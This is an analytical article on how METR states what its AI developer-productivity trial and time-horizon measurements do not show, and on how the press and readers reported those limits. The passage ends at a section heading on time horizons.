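# How METR states what its results do not show

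## What did METR say its developer study does not show?

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and what risks follow. It publishes its findings so that the public, governments and companies can judge whether the makers of advanced AI are on track to lose control of it. Donations pay for most of this work. METR takes no funding from AI companies, but it uses free access to their models and has piloted risk assessments with several of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

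METR publishes non-claims alongside some of its results. A non-claim is a conclusion that authors expect readers to draw but say their evidence does not support. Calling a conclusion a non-claim leaves open whether it is true.

METR has said what its results do not show for two bodies of work. One is a measure called the 50% time horizon. To calculate it, METR records how long human experts need to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs an AI agent (a model with tools for acting on a computer) on the same tasks and fits a curve for the agent's chance of success against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half, so an agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*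 gives this definition and explains that the number measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works.

The other is a randomised trial from 2025, the developer study, in which METR tested whether AI tools make experienced programmers faster.

### The study and its result

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) covers 16 developers and 246 tasks between February and June 2025. The developers worked on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, the projects were ten years old and had more than 1.1 million lines of code, and each developer had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 contributions to it. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

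Each developer listed real work the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed", nearly always by a simulated coin flip. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or code submissions, which AI can increase without anyone getting more done. This study avoided that problem by defining each task before anyone knew whether AI would be allowed.

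On the 136 tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, with Anthropic's models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the other 110 tasks, they worked without generative AI.

The tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

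The 19% comes from a regression, and the raw averages look worse for AI. Becker and colleagues fitted

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

where T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the coin allowed AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's own forecast for the task without AI, and ε is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. The percentage change in time is then e^β − 1, so a β of about 0.174 gives 19%. Dividing the average time with AI allowed by the average time without it gives a gap of 34%. Chance had put slightly harder tasks on the AI side (an average forecast of 116 minutes without AI, against 106), and the regression corrects for that.

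METR (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, as +2% to +39%. The interval is wide enough to include both a slowdown too small to notice and one twice the headline figure, but the 20% saving that the developers believed in is far outside it. Because METR did not draw its developers at random from a larger population, the interval expresses only the uncertainty about AI's effect in this setting. Further analysis of these 246 tasks cannot extend it to programmers elsewhere.

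### The table in the appendix

In an appendix table, Becker and colleagues list claims that their study does not support with evidence. The left column, headed "We do *not* provide evidence that:", lists the claims, and the right column clarifies each one. The table has four rows in the first version of the paper, from 12 July 2025.

The first disclaimer is about software developers in general. METR says it provides no evidence that AI fails to speed up "many or most" of them, and clarifies that it does not claim its developers or projects represent a majority, or even a plurality, of software work. The results are hard to generalise because of who took part. METR looked for volunteers through its professional networks, Reddit forums and the code-hosting site GitHub, got 51 replies to a preliminary survey, and narrowed these to about 20 people with long records on their projects. That experience,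 which a programmer in their first week on a project would lack, also seems to be part of the reason AI slowed them down. METR found what it calls moderate evidence that developers lost more time to AI on the kinds of task they already knew well. One developer remarked that no AI agent could beat the dedicated maintainer of a very specialised piece of code.

On other occupations, METR clarifies: "We only study software development". Every task was work on a software project, so the data include no lawyers or copywriters. METR does cite research that found substantial productivity gains outside software.

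The row on near-future AI covers only the same developers working on the same projects with newer AI. METR explains that AI progress is hard to predict and had been substantial over the previous five years. The study can't show a trend because it tested tools from only one period. The developers finished most of the tasks in February and March 2025, before Anthropic had released Claude 4 Opus. Becker and colleagues also had some reason to expect change. In preliminary tests, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet without human help could often write the core of a solution for tasks from these same projects, although they typically left out documentation and important tests. By February 2026, after a follow-up study, METR thought it likely that AI was helping developers more than it had a year earlier.

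Finally, METR says its study does not rule out a speedup from better use of the AI that already existed. Cursor has the underlying model use few tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes), its prompts and supporting software may not be the best possible, and further training on a particular project might help. The study tested only ordinary use. Developers had a half-hour call with some training in Cursor and then worked as they saw fit. They used no AI in about one in six of the screen recordings METR labelled from tasks where AI was allowed. Nobody in the study tried, for example, having one model make many attempts in parallel and a second model pick the best one, so the data can't show whether that would have reversed the slowdown.

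A revised version of the paper, also from July 2025, has two more rows. In one, Becker and colleagues say they provide no evidence that developers with much more AI experience would fail to see a speedup. In the original analysis, only one developer had more than 50 hours of practice with Cursor, and that developer was faster with AI. After publication, a second developer, whom AI had slowed down, told them about a reporting mistake and said the correct figure was more than 100 hours before the study began. Including both developers changes the group's estimate from roughly a 25% speedup to roughly zero, which does little to settle the question.

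In the other new row, METR cautions against concluding that AI did not speed these developers up on *any* task. That mistake would come from reading an average as if it held in every case, whereas the other rows concern extending the result to other people or later models. METR clarifies that, by its estimates, AI slowed down 75% of the developers and some of the rest gained, but this does not quite address the row, which is about tasks. Its analysis of the forecasts is more relevant. AI did not slow developers down on the tasks where they had predicted the largest savings, a third or more. The effect on any single task is unknowable, because a developer did each task only once, under one condition.

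### How to read a row

The table's heading contains a negative, and so does every row beneath it, which makes the table easy to misread.

Read with its heading, the row on most developers means that METR does not provide evidence that AI fails to speed up most developers. METR did not write that AI speeds up most developers, though a hurried reader may cancel the two negatives and conclude this. The first negative is about the evidence and the second is about what AI does, so they do not cancel.

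Suppose that experts on big, old codebases make up a tenth of all developers, and that AI slows them by 19% while everyone else works 20% faster with it. Now suppose instead that AI slows every developer by 19%. METR could have gotten exactly the same results from its 16 developers in either case, so the results don't show whether AI speeds up most developers or none. Since the row means only this, quoting it as METR's endorsement of AI coding tools is as large an error as quoting the 19% as a verdict on all programmers.

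Read literally, though, "do not provide evidence" is probably slightly too strong. "Do not provide enough evidence to conclude" would be clumsier but more accurate, because evidence comes in degrees. Someone who expected a 38% time saving in this setting, as the machine-learning researchers did, has some reason to lower their estimates for similar settings after learning of a slowdown. Becker and colleagues reason similarly when they write that the slowdown is "some evidence" that AI does less well in practice than its benchmark scores may suggest.

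In all six rows, METR also tries to keep readers from thinking less of AI than the data warrant, and in none does it warn against thinking more of it. This fits METR's (2025) later statement that it had worried people would take the result to mean AI tools are not generally capable or useful.

### Where else the limits appeared

In the first version of the paper, the table is on page 17, after four pages of references, but the introduction gives most of the same limits on page 3, directly after the main results. METR writes there that the results "do *not* imply" that current AI is useless in many realistic, economically relevant settings, or that future models will fail to speed up developers in the setting studied. It adds that better prompting or further training of the existing systems might yet produce a speedup. "Do not imply" is the better wording, because it allows that the results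 could still be weak evidence for these claims.

METR returns to the limits on page 12, in a section titled "Key Caveats", which opens the discussion of setting with a warning against overgeneralising. Unlike the table, this section lists the features of the setting that METR thinks contributed to the slowdown, namely the developers' familiarity with the code and the size and maturity of the projects. METR adds that much software work has neither. It also states the point once without a double negative, writing that its results are *consistent with* substantial speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. Neither passage singles out other occupations, although the introduction's phrase "economically relevant settings" is broad enough to include them.

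The abstract describes the study's scope instead of listing what the study does not show. Its first few sentences include the phrases "early-2025 AI tools", "moderate AI experience" and "mature projects", and a careful reader could work out several of the non-claims from those. METR took the same approach with the main chart, explaining that it put the developers' experience, the size of the projects and the number of participants in the title and subtitle.

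METR also posted a thread about the study on the social network X, which METR's *Progress Report* (2025) links to. The thread includes a two-item list that opens "What we're NOT saying". This is plainer than the heading in the paper, and someone scrolling past will understand it faster. It also concerns what METR is claiming, while the table concerns what the data can support. In the *Progress Report*, a summary of a few pages, METR shortened the warning further, to a note beside the 19% figure that calls the result a snapshot of early-2025 AI capabilities "in a specific relevant setting".

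## Why does METR publish such lists, and should they be expected to work?

In August 2025, a month after the developer study came out, METR published an account of how it had decided to present the result. The account deals mostly with the headline and the main chart and never mentions the appendix table, but the problem it describes largely explains the table. METR often has results that surprise people, and it can usually guess how people will misread them, so it has to decide how much to do about those misreadings.

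METR could publish only the conclusions it believes, but that works only if METR is right about AI. It thought "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a much safer lesson from the developer study than "AI slows down developers". The statistics behind the slowdown were weaker, and METR suspected that it might not hold for other ways of working or for later models, so it considered downplaying the finding. Many of its researchers think that current systems can already do impressive things and are improving quickly, and they worry that humanity is unprepared. If they are overestimating AI, a measured slowdown is the sort of evidence that should correct them, and downplaying it would mislead everyone else too.

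Alternatively, METR could report the bare data and leave the interpretation to readers. That would limit the harm from its own opinions, but readers would have to work out how far the result extends, and METR expects people in a hurry or new to the subject to get this wrong in predictable ways. Refusing to write summaries wouldn't help either, because other people would write them, with less knowledge of the study and probably less care. METR says it tries to give the most accurate description it can at every length, from one sentence to the full paper.

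A non-claim avoids much of this dilemma. To write that it has no evidence either way on whether AI speeds up most developers, METR only needs to know whom it studied. An AI enthusiast and an AI sceptic could both agree with that statement. This is probably the best argument for such lists, although METR doesn't make it.

METR could also learn from a recent misreading of its March 2025 time-horizon paper, which found that AI agents were completing longer and longer tasks. Many people took this as a claim about all tasks, but METR had felt comfortable making it only about software tasks that a program can score automatically. The paper discussed this limit at length, but METR later wished it had been clearer elsewhere, such as in the blog post.

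METR's *Research Update*, a small follow-up to the developer study, covers 18 tasks from two of the open-source projects in that study. METR had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt them, and the agent's code passed the maintainers' automatic tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and judged that none was fit to merge as it stood. It estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to fix each one, on tasks that had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average. A reader who applies the time horizon to all work therefore assumes that it makes no difference whether work is scored by automatic tests or by human reviewers.

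### The title of the chart

METR thought that people might share the main chart of the developer study widely, and that many or most viewers would look at nothing else. It considered giving the chart the same title as the paper, but "Measuring the Impact of…" doesn't give the result, and METR expected viewers to draw their own conclusions.

"Developers Overestimate Speedup" was an attractive alternative title, and the evidence for it was stronger, because the confidence interval nearly reaches zero but excludes the savings that developers believed in. METR also thought the expectation gap was more likely to hold in other settings than the 19% figure. It still based the title on "AI Slows Down Developers" because it was confident that it had measured a real effect in the people it studied. The alternative would have hidden that effect, because a developer who expects to save 24% of their time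 and saves 10% has also overestimated the speedup. METR felt a particular duty to report the slowdown clearly because it was in some tension with its own time-horizon results. It then put as much context as it could into the title and subtitle.

METR deserves credit for this decision, which was the right one. Its researchers had a respectable statistical reason to lead with the finding that better fit their views, but they led with the other one. The decision does carry a risk, because people who describe the chart from memory will remember "slows down" more easily than the qualifiers.

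A chart with a good title can still mislead in other ways. In September 2025 METR replaced a chart that had communicated an exploratory result badly. The chart probably came from the *Research Update*, whose main result, no successes in a sample of 15, is hard to chart without misleading readers. The simplest formula for a confidence interval gives a range from 0% to 0%, which implies that the agent could never succeed. But if the agent produced acceptable work one time in ten, a sample of 15 would still contain no successes about a fifth of the time. The post has a section of caveats and describes its sample as small, so if this was the chart, METR had to replace it even though the text already stated the result's limits.

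### What the table leaves out

Every row of the appendix table addresses a way readers might underrate AI. No row mentions the small sample, the wide confidence interval, or the expectation gap, which needs its own row.

METR regards the gap as the more general finding, but the developers' side of it comes from 16 people looking back on their own work. The 88 economists and machine-learning researchers were predicting the result of an experiment that METR had described to them, not judging their own productivity. None of this shows that a web developer at a start-up who feels faster with AI is wrong. Yet Becker and colleagues write in their discussion that experts and developers "drastically overestimate" how useful AI is, and they don't limit that sentence to the setting they studied. METR could have added "developers in general cannot tell whether AI helps them" to its list of things the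 study does not show.

The list could also have included the claim that AI speeds up people who are new to a codebase. The study has no data on such people, but the paper calls its results consistent with the claim, and a hopeful reader may take that to mean the study found it.

The table can fairly be defended, because a list of non-claims is for the mistakes readers are likely to make, and somebody who has just seen a chart about AI slowing developers down is unlikely to overestimate AI. Readers of the time-horizon results were more likely to overestimate it, and METR's regrets about those results, like several of its later warnings, concern that mistake. Much of what is missing from the table is elsewhere in the paper. Becker and colleagues show the confidence interval on the main chart, and they admit that they can't entirely rule out some artefact of the experiment as a cause of the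 slowdown. They call their analysis of the causes speculative, because the sample is too small to support many comparisons between subgroups.

But this defence is incomplete by METR's own reasoning. METR declined to lead with the expectation gap partly because it might be overestimating AI. The same worry applies to its choice of rows, since researchers who expect rapid progress will most easily imagine readers being too pessimistic. The caveats in the main text also tend to address pessimism, and Becker and colleagues even write there that these developers may soon see a significant speedup if progress continues. METR does caution against optimism in the *Research Update*, where it points out that it chose tasks with many good tests, which may be more clearly specified than ordinary work, so agents could do worse elsewhere. For the developer study, it could have asked a few people who doubt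 AI's usefulness which wrong conclusions they expected readers to draw, and added a row or two.

### Do caveats reach readers?

The closest research is on health news, where journalists often work from a press release instead of the scientific paper. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) compared 996 press releases from universities and journals with the 1,250 news stories that followed. When a press release warned that a correlation might not be causal, 46% of the news stories did too, compared with 10% when it didn't. Press releases with caveats were no less likely to get into the news.

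These figures are only correlations, and the press releases with caveats may have differed in other ways. Sumner and colleagues also point out that only about one press release in seven had caveats, and that journalists might ignore them more often if they became common. This is a reason for METR not to attach a long list to everything it publishes.

*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) tested this in a randomised trial. Nine British press offices sent the researchers 312 press releases shortly before publication. For about half, chosen at random, the researchers suggested adding a statement about whether the study could establish cause and effect, which for most of the studies meant a caveat. They then found 2,257 news items from the releases. Such statements appeared in 15% of the news from releases that had received a suggestion and in 10% of the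 rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

However, the trial was a weak test, because the press offices rejected about four in ten of the suggestions and often included a statement when nobody had suggested one. When Adams and colleagues sorted the releases by what they finally contained, the figures were 20% for releases with a statement and under 1% for those without. This comparison isn't randomised, so it has the same weakness as the earlier study, but it's hard to see where else most journalists would have found the statement.

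| Comparison | News with a caveat, if the release had one | News with a caveat, if it had none | Releases covered, with a caveat | Releases covered, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumner and colleagues, caveats about cause | 46% | 10% | 63% | 47% |
| Sumner and colleagues, caveats about health advice | 47% | 8.5% | 48% | 56% |
| Adams and colleagues, as randomised (statement suggested or not) | 15% | 10% | 53% | 56% |
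| Adams and colleagues, by final wording | 20% | under 1% | 66% | 52% |

Even in the more favourable comparison from the trial, four out of five news items left the statement out. Adams and colleagues had more success with the wording of the claim itself. News headlines matched the strength of the evidence 60% of the time when the press release's headline did, and 32% when it didn't. The randomised comparison of wording also found a small gain, 56% against 52%. This gives some support to METR's decision to put the limits in its chart's title, and a reason to expect less of a separate list.

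Readers must understand a caveat correctly as well as see it. *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (Bott, Bratton and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 164 people read shortened press releases. About half of them rated how confident the researchers seemed, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the others rated how interesting the story was. A general call for more research lowered perceived confidence by about 14 points, and a caveat that also explained why more research was needed lowered it by about 19. Interest did not change. In a mock newsroom, 29 journalism students were about as likely to choose a press release with a caveat as one without.

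This is encouraging for METR, whose table gives a specific clarification for every row. But in another experiment Bott and colleagues used nonsense caveats, in which a phrase like "one limitation" introduced an irrelevant fact, and perceived confidence still fell by about six points. Readers evidently respond to the phrase even when the fact after it gives them no reason to. Someone skimming METR's table could likewise decide that METR is unsure about the slowdown, when METR is fairly sure of it and wants to limit where people apply it. The experiments measured how confident the researchers seemed. They don't show whether readers understand how far a result extends, remember a caveat later or act on it.

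Cautious wording may also reduce reach on social media. *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion* (Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to score how uncertain more than two million Twitter posts about research sounded. Among posts by the same user, one that scored one standard deviation more uncertain got about 4% fewer retweets. In an experiment, 292 people were also slightly less willing to share tentative versions of posts than confident ones. METR says it puts accuracy ahead of influence, so it would presumably accept a loss of this size. The loss may not apply to the chart, because "experienced open-source developers" narrows a claim without making it sound uncertain the way "might" does. The study did not test whether narrowing a claim has the same effect as hedging it.

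Another worry is that repeating a false claim to deny it strengthens belief in it. According to *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, the only clear demonstration was an unpublished study of a flyer about the flu vaccine, whose readers misremembered many of the listed myths as facts half an hour later. Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, ran three experiments with 1,156 people. Some participants read, for example, that a footballer's absence was not due to a failed drug test, without having heard the rumour before. The denial did not make them rely on the rumour more, either immediately or, in the second experiment, a week later. The evidence was mixed only in the third, for which the researchers had picked denials that readers would distrust. METR's list is therefore unlikely to strengthen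 belief in the conclusions it says its results do not support. However, *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* describes how memory may keep a claim and drop its negation. A cropped screenshot of METR's table can also drop the disclaimer, which appears only in the heading. Without it, the row on most developers says that AI does not speed them up.

### How far health news resembles METR's case

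The biggest difference is where the caveat appears. The health researchers studied caveats in press releases, which journalists work from. METR's equivalent would be a blog post, a thread or the chart, but the table is in an appendix to the paper. Most of the health papers presumably discussed their limitations too, so the table is better compared with news stories whose press releases had no caveat, and few of those stories mentioned one.

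METR's caveats also differ in kind from the health caveats, most of which concerned cause and effect. METR's randomisation addresses that problem, and its caveats are about which people and tools the result covers. Adams and colleagues expect journalists to respond to cautious wording whatever the reason for it, but say this still has to be confirmed. Many people who pass on a result about AI and programming also have a product to sell or an argument to win, and some of them will knowingly drop a caveat that weakens their case.

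If the health figures did apply to METR's work, between a fifth and a half of news stories would repeat a limit that METR stated in its announcement, but at most about one in ten would repeat a limit it stated only in the appendix.

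## Did press and public respect the limits of the developer study?

In seven news reports from July 2025 to July 2026, reporters usually included some of the limits METR stated in the article but left them out of the headline. These reports are too few and too haphazardly selected to give rates for the press as a whole.

### The headlines

Of the seven headlines, only Reuters' *AI slows down some experienced software developers, study finds* (2025) limits the result to experienced developers, and the word "some" limits it further. Two trade publications for IT workers dropped the limit. ITPro's *Think AI coding tools are speeding up work?* continues "they're actually slowing developers down", and the "you" in IT Brew's *AI coding tools might actually be slowing you down* (2025) could be anyone who writes code. Perrigo's *AI Promised Faster Coding. This Study Disagrees* (2025), in Time magazine,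 doesn't specify a group of developers either. The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025) is true because of the word "can". Davison's headline on IBM's website, *Does AI really make coding faster?*, is a question.

Sina's *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026), an item on a Chinese news portal, has the latest and least careful headline, which means "Writing code with AI lowers developers' efficiency by 19%". The arithmetic is also slightly off. If a task takes 19% longer, output per hour falls by 1 − 1/1.19, or about 16%.

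Republication can make a good headline worse. Allwork.Space retitled the Reuters story *AI Tools Backfire, Dramatically Slowing Down Senior Programmers, New Study Finds* (2025), and "dramatically" is hard to square with a confidence interval that starts at 2%. People who know the study's limits also write unqualified headlines. Becker and Rush's paper thanks the blogger Steve Newman for close review, yet his *Not So Fast* (2025) has "AI Coding Tools Can Actually Reduce Productivity" in its title and mentions experienced developers only in the subtitle.

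The word "experienced" also doesn't fully describe the limit, since a programmer with twenty years of experience may have only just joined a project. Reuters made the limit clear in its first sentence by restricting the slowdown to code the developers already knew. ITPro wrongly reported that the developers had at least five years of experience, when five years was the average time they had spent on their own project.

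### The articles

| Report | Headline limited to experienced developers? | Text dates the tools? | Text repeats a non-claim? | Correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Yes | Yes | Yes | No evidence became an expectation |
| Perrigo (Time) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| ITPro | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| IT Brew | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Decoder | No | Yes | No | – |
| Davison (IBM) | No | Only by model version | No | – |
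| Sina | No | No | Yes | In part |

Five of the seven reports repeated at least one of METR's statements of what the study does not show, which is better than research on health news would have suggested, but none mentioned the appendix table. IT Brew and ITPro quoted the paper's introduction. eWeek's *Surprise*, which also had an unqualified headline, quoted the introduction on future models. Reporters evidently used the limits that METR put next to its main result.

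Reuters made the most instructive change when it reported that the authors "do not expect the slowdown to apply in other scenarios", such as junior engineers or people working in unfamiliar code. The paper doesn't go that far. Becker and colleagues had no data on such people and wrote only that their results were consistent with AI helping such people. Reuters quoted both lead authors, so one of them may have told the reporter this, in which case the sentence accurately reports an opinion. But a reader can't tell from the article that it is an opinion, and could easily cite it as METR's finding that AI helps junior engineers.

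Sina also turned this gap in the data into a claim, but a different one. It reported that the effect on junior developers and on engineers new to a codebase may be smaller, which suggests that AI slows them down too, but by less.

Other sentences are accurate but invite a broader conclusion. Reuters wrote that the findings challenge the belief that AI "always" makes expensive engineers much more productive. Bizz Buzz's *Does AI make coders faster?* (2026) opens with a similar statement about the belief that AI tools "automatically" boost workplace productivity. Both statements are correct, because a single counterexample refutes "always" or "automatically". But few people believe anything that strong, and a reader may come away doubting the more plausible belief that AI usually helps. Bizz Buzz also generalized from software to the whole workplace, and none of the seven reports in the table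 mentioned that METR had studied only software developers.

All seven reported the expectation gap. This contradicts a reader of the technology site OSnews, who called the gap the most damning part of the study and complained that almost every article ignored it. The reports mostly left out how little the study reveals about the gap. Davison did better by asking Nate Rush, one of the two lead authors, what caused it. Rush answered that the work "does not fully speak to" the question. He added that the study measured only time savings, which are one aspect of productivity. METR's table omits that limit, which matters if AI changes the quality of the code or how tiring the work is.

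### Authors, participants and readers

Rush also asked a blogger on Hacker News, a discussion forum popular with programmers, to qualify the title of a post about the study. The blogger kept the title and promised a correction in the text. As in the press, this left the claim at the top and put the limits further down, where fewer people read.

Some readers used METR's table to correct each other. In one online discussion, a commenter copied the four rows of the first version because somebody had apparently taken them for counter-claims. The commenter correctly explained that the rows set the scope of the study and don't contradict its findings, and that a contradiction would take equally rigorous evidence from the other settings. The exchange also shows that people who dislike the result can present the disclaimers as a retreat, which METR may not have foreseen.

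One OSnews reader singled out the phrase about experienced developers working on their own repositories as the important part, but then concluded that AI slows you down when you know what you're doing. That turns a description of the study's participants into a general claim about experts. The site's own commentary was more careful. It said the study "isn't a smoking gun" and expected results to differ by profession and even by task. *AI coding tools make developers slower but they think they’re faster*, a post on Bucknell University's website, said the paper should reach every chief executive hoping to downsize with AI. Such an executive could learn from the paper to distrust promises of easy savings, but not whether their own staff work faster with AI.

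Two participants gave accounts that fit METR's limits fairly well. Quentin Anthony finished his tasks 38% faster with AI and was one of four developers it sped up, The Decoder reported in an update two days after its original article. The 38% is a rough figure because each developer did only about 15 tasks. Anthony blamed the general slowdown on how people use the tools, comparing a language model to a button that offers a small chance of solving everything at once. He advised starting new chats often, choosing models for their particular strengths and limiting the time spent on them. Perrigo and Davison both quoted the button remark to explain why AI slowed developers down, but neither mentioned that AI had sped Anthony up, which would have illustrated METR's point that the average doesn't hold for everybody.

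The other participant, Domenic Denicola, maintains jsdom, a project of about a million lines that imitates much of a web browser. He did 19 tasks for the study in March and April 2025, nine of them with AI allowed. One of the nine, a performance problem he had expected to fix in half an hour, took more than four hours. He wondered whether METR had been unlucky, but decided it was a mistake to second-guess single tasks, since he had overestimated some and underestimated others, both with AI allowed and without.

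Denicola, who had experienced the slowdown himself, doubts that inexperience with AI explains much of it, because he found Cursor's agent mode easy to learn. He puts more weight on the size of the codebase, the expertise of the developers and the unreliability of the models. His agent kept ignoring the project's conventions, even with many examples in neighbouring folders. He also stresses how early the study took place, since Cursor had made agent mode its default only in February 2025 and OpenAI's Codex agent wasn't out yet. He expects the largest gains from running many agents in parallel, which the study wasn't set up to measure. This is close to METR's own disclaimer about better ways of using existing AI.

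### The February 2026 update

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results and explained why they didn't trust them. Ten of the original 16 developers came back, and 47 new ones joined from a more varied set of projects, some of them small or new. Together they contributed more than 800 tasks, which METR randomised as before.

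AI reduced the time returning developers took on a task by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so neither result would establish a speedup even if the experiment had run perfectly.

The follow-up study had problems, mainly because of selection effects, which are biases that arise when the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made it easier to decline. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer admitted to avoiding tasks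 that would take twenty hours by hand but two with AI.

Random assignment can't fix this, because it only balances the tasks that developers submit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. Across all ten, AI saves 25% of the time. If the developer holds back four of the five tasks that AI helps with, the average saving on the remaining six is only about 8%. Even if the experiment measured that 8% perfectly, it would miss most of the time AI could save this developer.

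Some developers were also less likely to finish a task after learning that they couldn't use AI for it, and one finished none of the tasks without AI. This is a different problem because it damages the randomized comparison. If people give up on the hardest tasks, the ones they complete without AI will look quick. Developers also found it hard to say how long each task had taken, because they often worked on something else while an agent was running.

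METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup. That assumes developers hold back the tasks where AI saves the most time, and the first study gives some reason for doubt, because its developers thought AI was saving them time when it wasn't. Becker told Reuters that people keep using Cursor partly because it takes less effort, so some may refuse to work without AI because they find that unpleasant, whether or not it is slower. But in the first study, AI caused no slowdown on the tasks where developers had predicted the largest savings, so they could judge individual tasks to some extent. METR is probably right about the direction of the bias, but it doesn't know the size, and it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more AI was helping by early 2026.

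METR's belief that AI was helping more at all rests largely on conversations with participants. Its earlier study showed how unreliable such impressions can be, but the returning developers' results also suggest that AI was helping more.

### The row on near-future AI

In the third row of its table, METR said it had no evidence that newer AI would fail to speed up the same developers on the same projects. The update suggests this caution was wise, because anyone who had used the 19% slowdown as a forecast would probably have been wrong within a year. The update can't confirm the row, which makes no prediction, but it gives limited support to a bolder remark in the paper's discussion, that a significant speedup might come soon if progress continued. The support is limited because only the ten returning developers come close to matching the original setting, and they worked for a third of the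 original pay.

Later studies avoid some of these problems by addressing different questions. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. They found that both assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but that the gains didn't fully carry through to software output. For agents, this was because code review became a bottleneck. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR gave everyone the same task, making a model-training script run faster, and randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours of work to get as far as people using Opus 4.6 got in eight. Participants couldn't choose their tasks and didn't have to give up AI, which removes the two main reasons for selection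 in the earlier experiment. But since everyone had AI, the pilot can't show how either model compares with working without AI.

### Who mentions the update?

The press was still reporting the 19% figure as news in January 2026. Fortune ran *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time* (Rogelberg, 2026) under a headline that limits the finding to "one experiment". Two days later, Bizz Buzz called the six-month-old paper "a new study". The update was not yet public when these articles appeared.

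Sina doesn't have that excuse, because its item came out five months after METR's update. It gives no date for the experiment, doesn't mention the newer results and describes the limitations as those of "current" AI tools. The only clue to the data's age is the year in the source link's URL. By contrast, Dubach's blog post *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*, last updated in October 2026, dates the trial and mentions METR's later estimates, even though the older figure suits its argument better. Dating the result takes very little space. METR's update does so in its first sentence, which gives the months of the data and says the slowdown was among experienced open-source developers.

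## How has METR stated the limits of its time-horizon results, and did readers take them in?

METR has mostly had to keep readers from overestimating AI based on its time-horizon results. To do this, it has used lists, questions and answers, and a chart label, rather than a table like the one in the developer study.

### The warnings in order

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues, who reported that agents did worse on messier tasks. In the blog post that launched the paper, METR wrote that the best agents could not carry out substantive projects alone, directly replace human labour, or reliably handle even fairly low-skilled computer work such as remote executive assistance. METR added that capabilities were clearly growing very fast "in some sense", but it was unclear what this meant for the real world. This blunt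 warning has dated because it described the agents of early 2025 rather than the method.

In January 2026 METR published a note in which Kwa responded to nine months of misreadings. He wrote that many people overstate how precise the measurements are and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. The note is a bulleted list with eleven main points, some of them flat denials such as "Time horizon is not precise". These go further than the developer study's table, which leaves open whether AI speeds up most developers. Kwa rules out reading the horizon as how long an AI can work alone, because that isn't how it's defined. Elsewhere he says he still doesn't know why OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success at it on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs.

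METR published its web page on time horizons, which includes questions and answers, on 6 February 2026. In three answers that begin with "No", METR says that a time horizon is not how long an agent can act on its own, that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do every intellectual task that takes a person two hours, and that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs. In another answer, METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, but it expects the trend there to be similar. Kwa had estimated that this measurement would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, while METR's whole suite has 228.

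METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a note from March, has a table that lists sources of uncertainty rather than conclusions to avoid. The main source is the choice of tasks, since so few are spread across the range from one second to more than 20 hours. On 8 May METR added an early measurement of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with the label "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". This is the shortest of the warnings and the most likely to be included when people share screenshots of the chart.

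METR's update of 20 November is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its main headings include "Robustness Checks" and "Discussion", but none is devoted to what the results do not show. The tasks changed more than the warnings did. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting, METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. For example, models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had previously listed work without a checkable answer as something its horizons don't cover, and it has now begun to measure some of that work.

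### What 4 hours 49 minutes means

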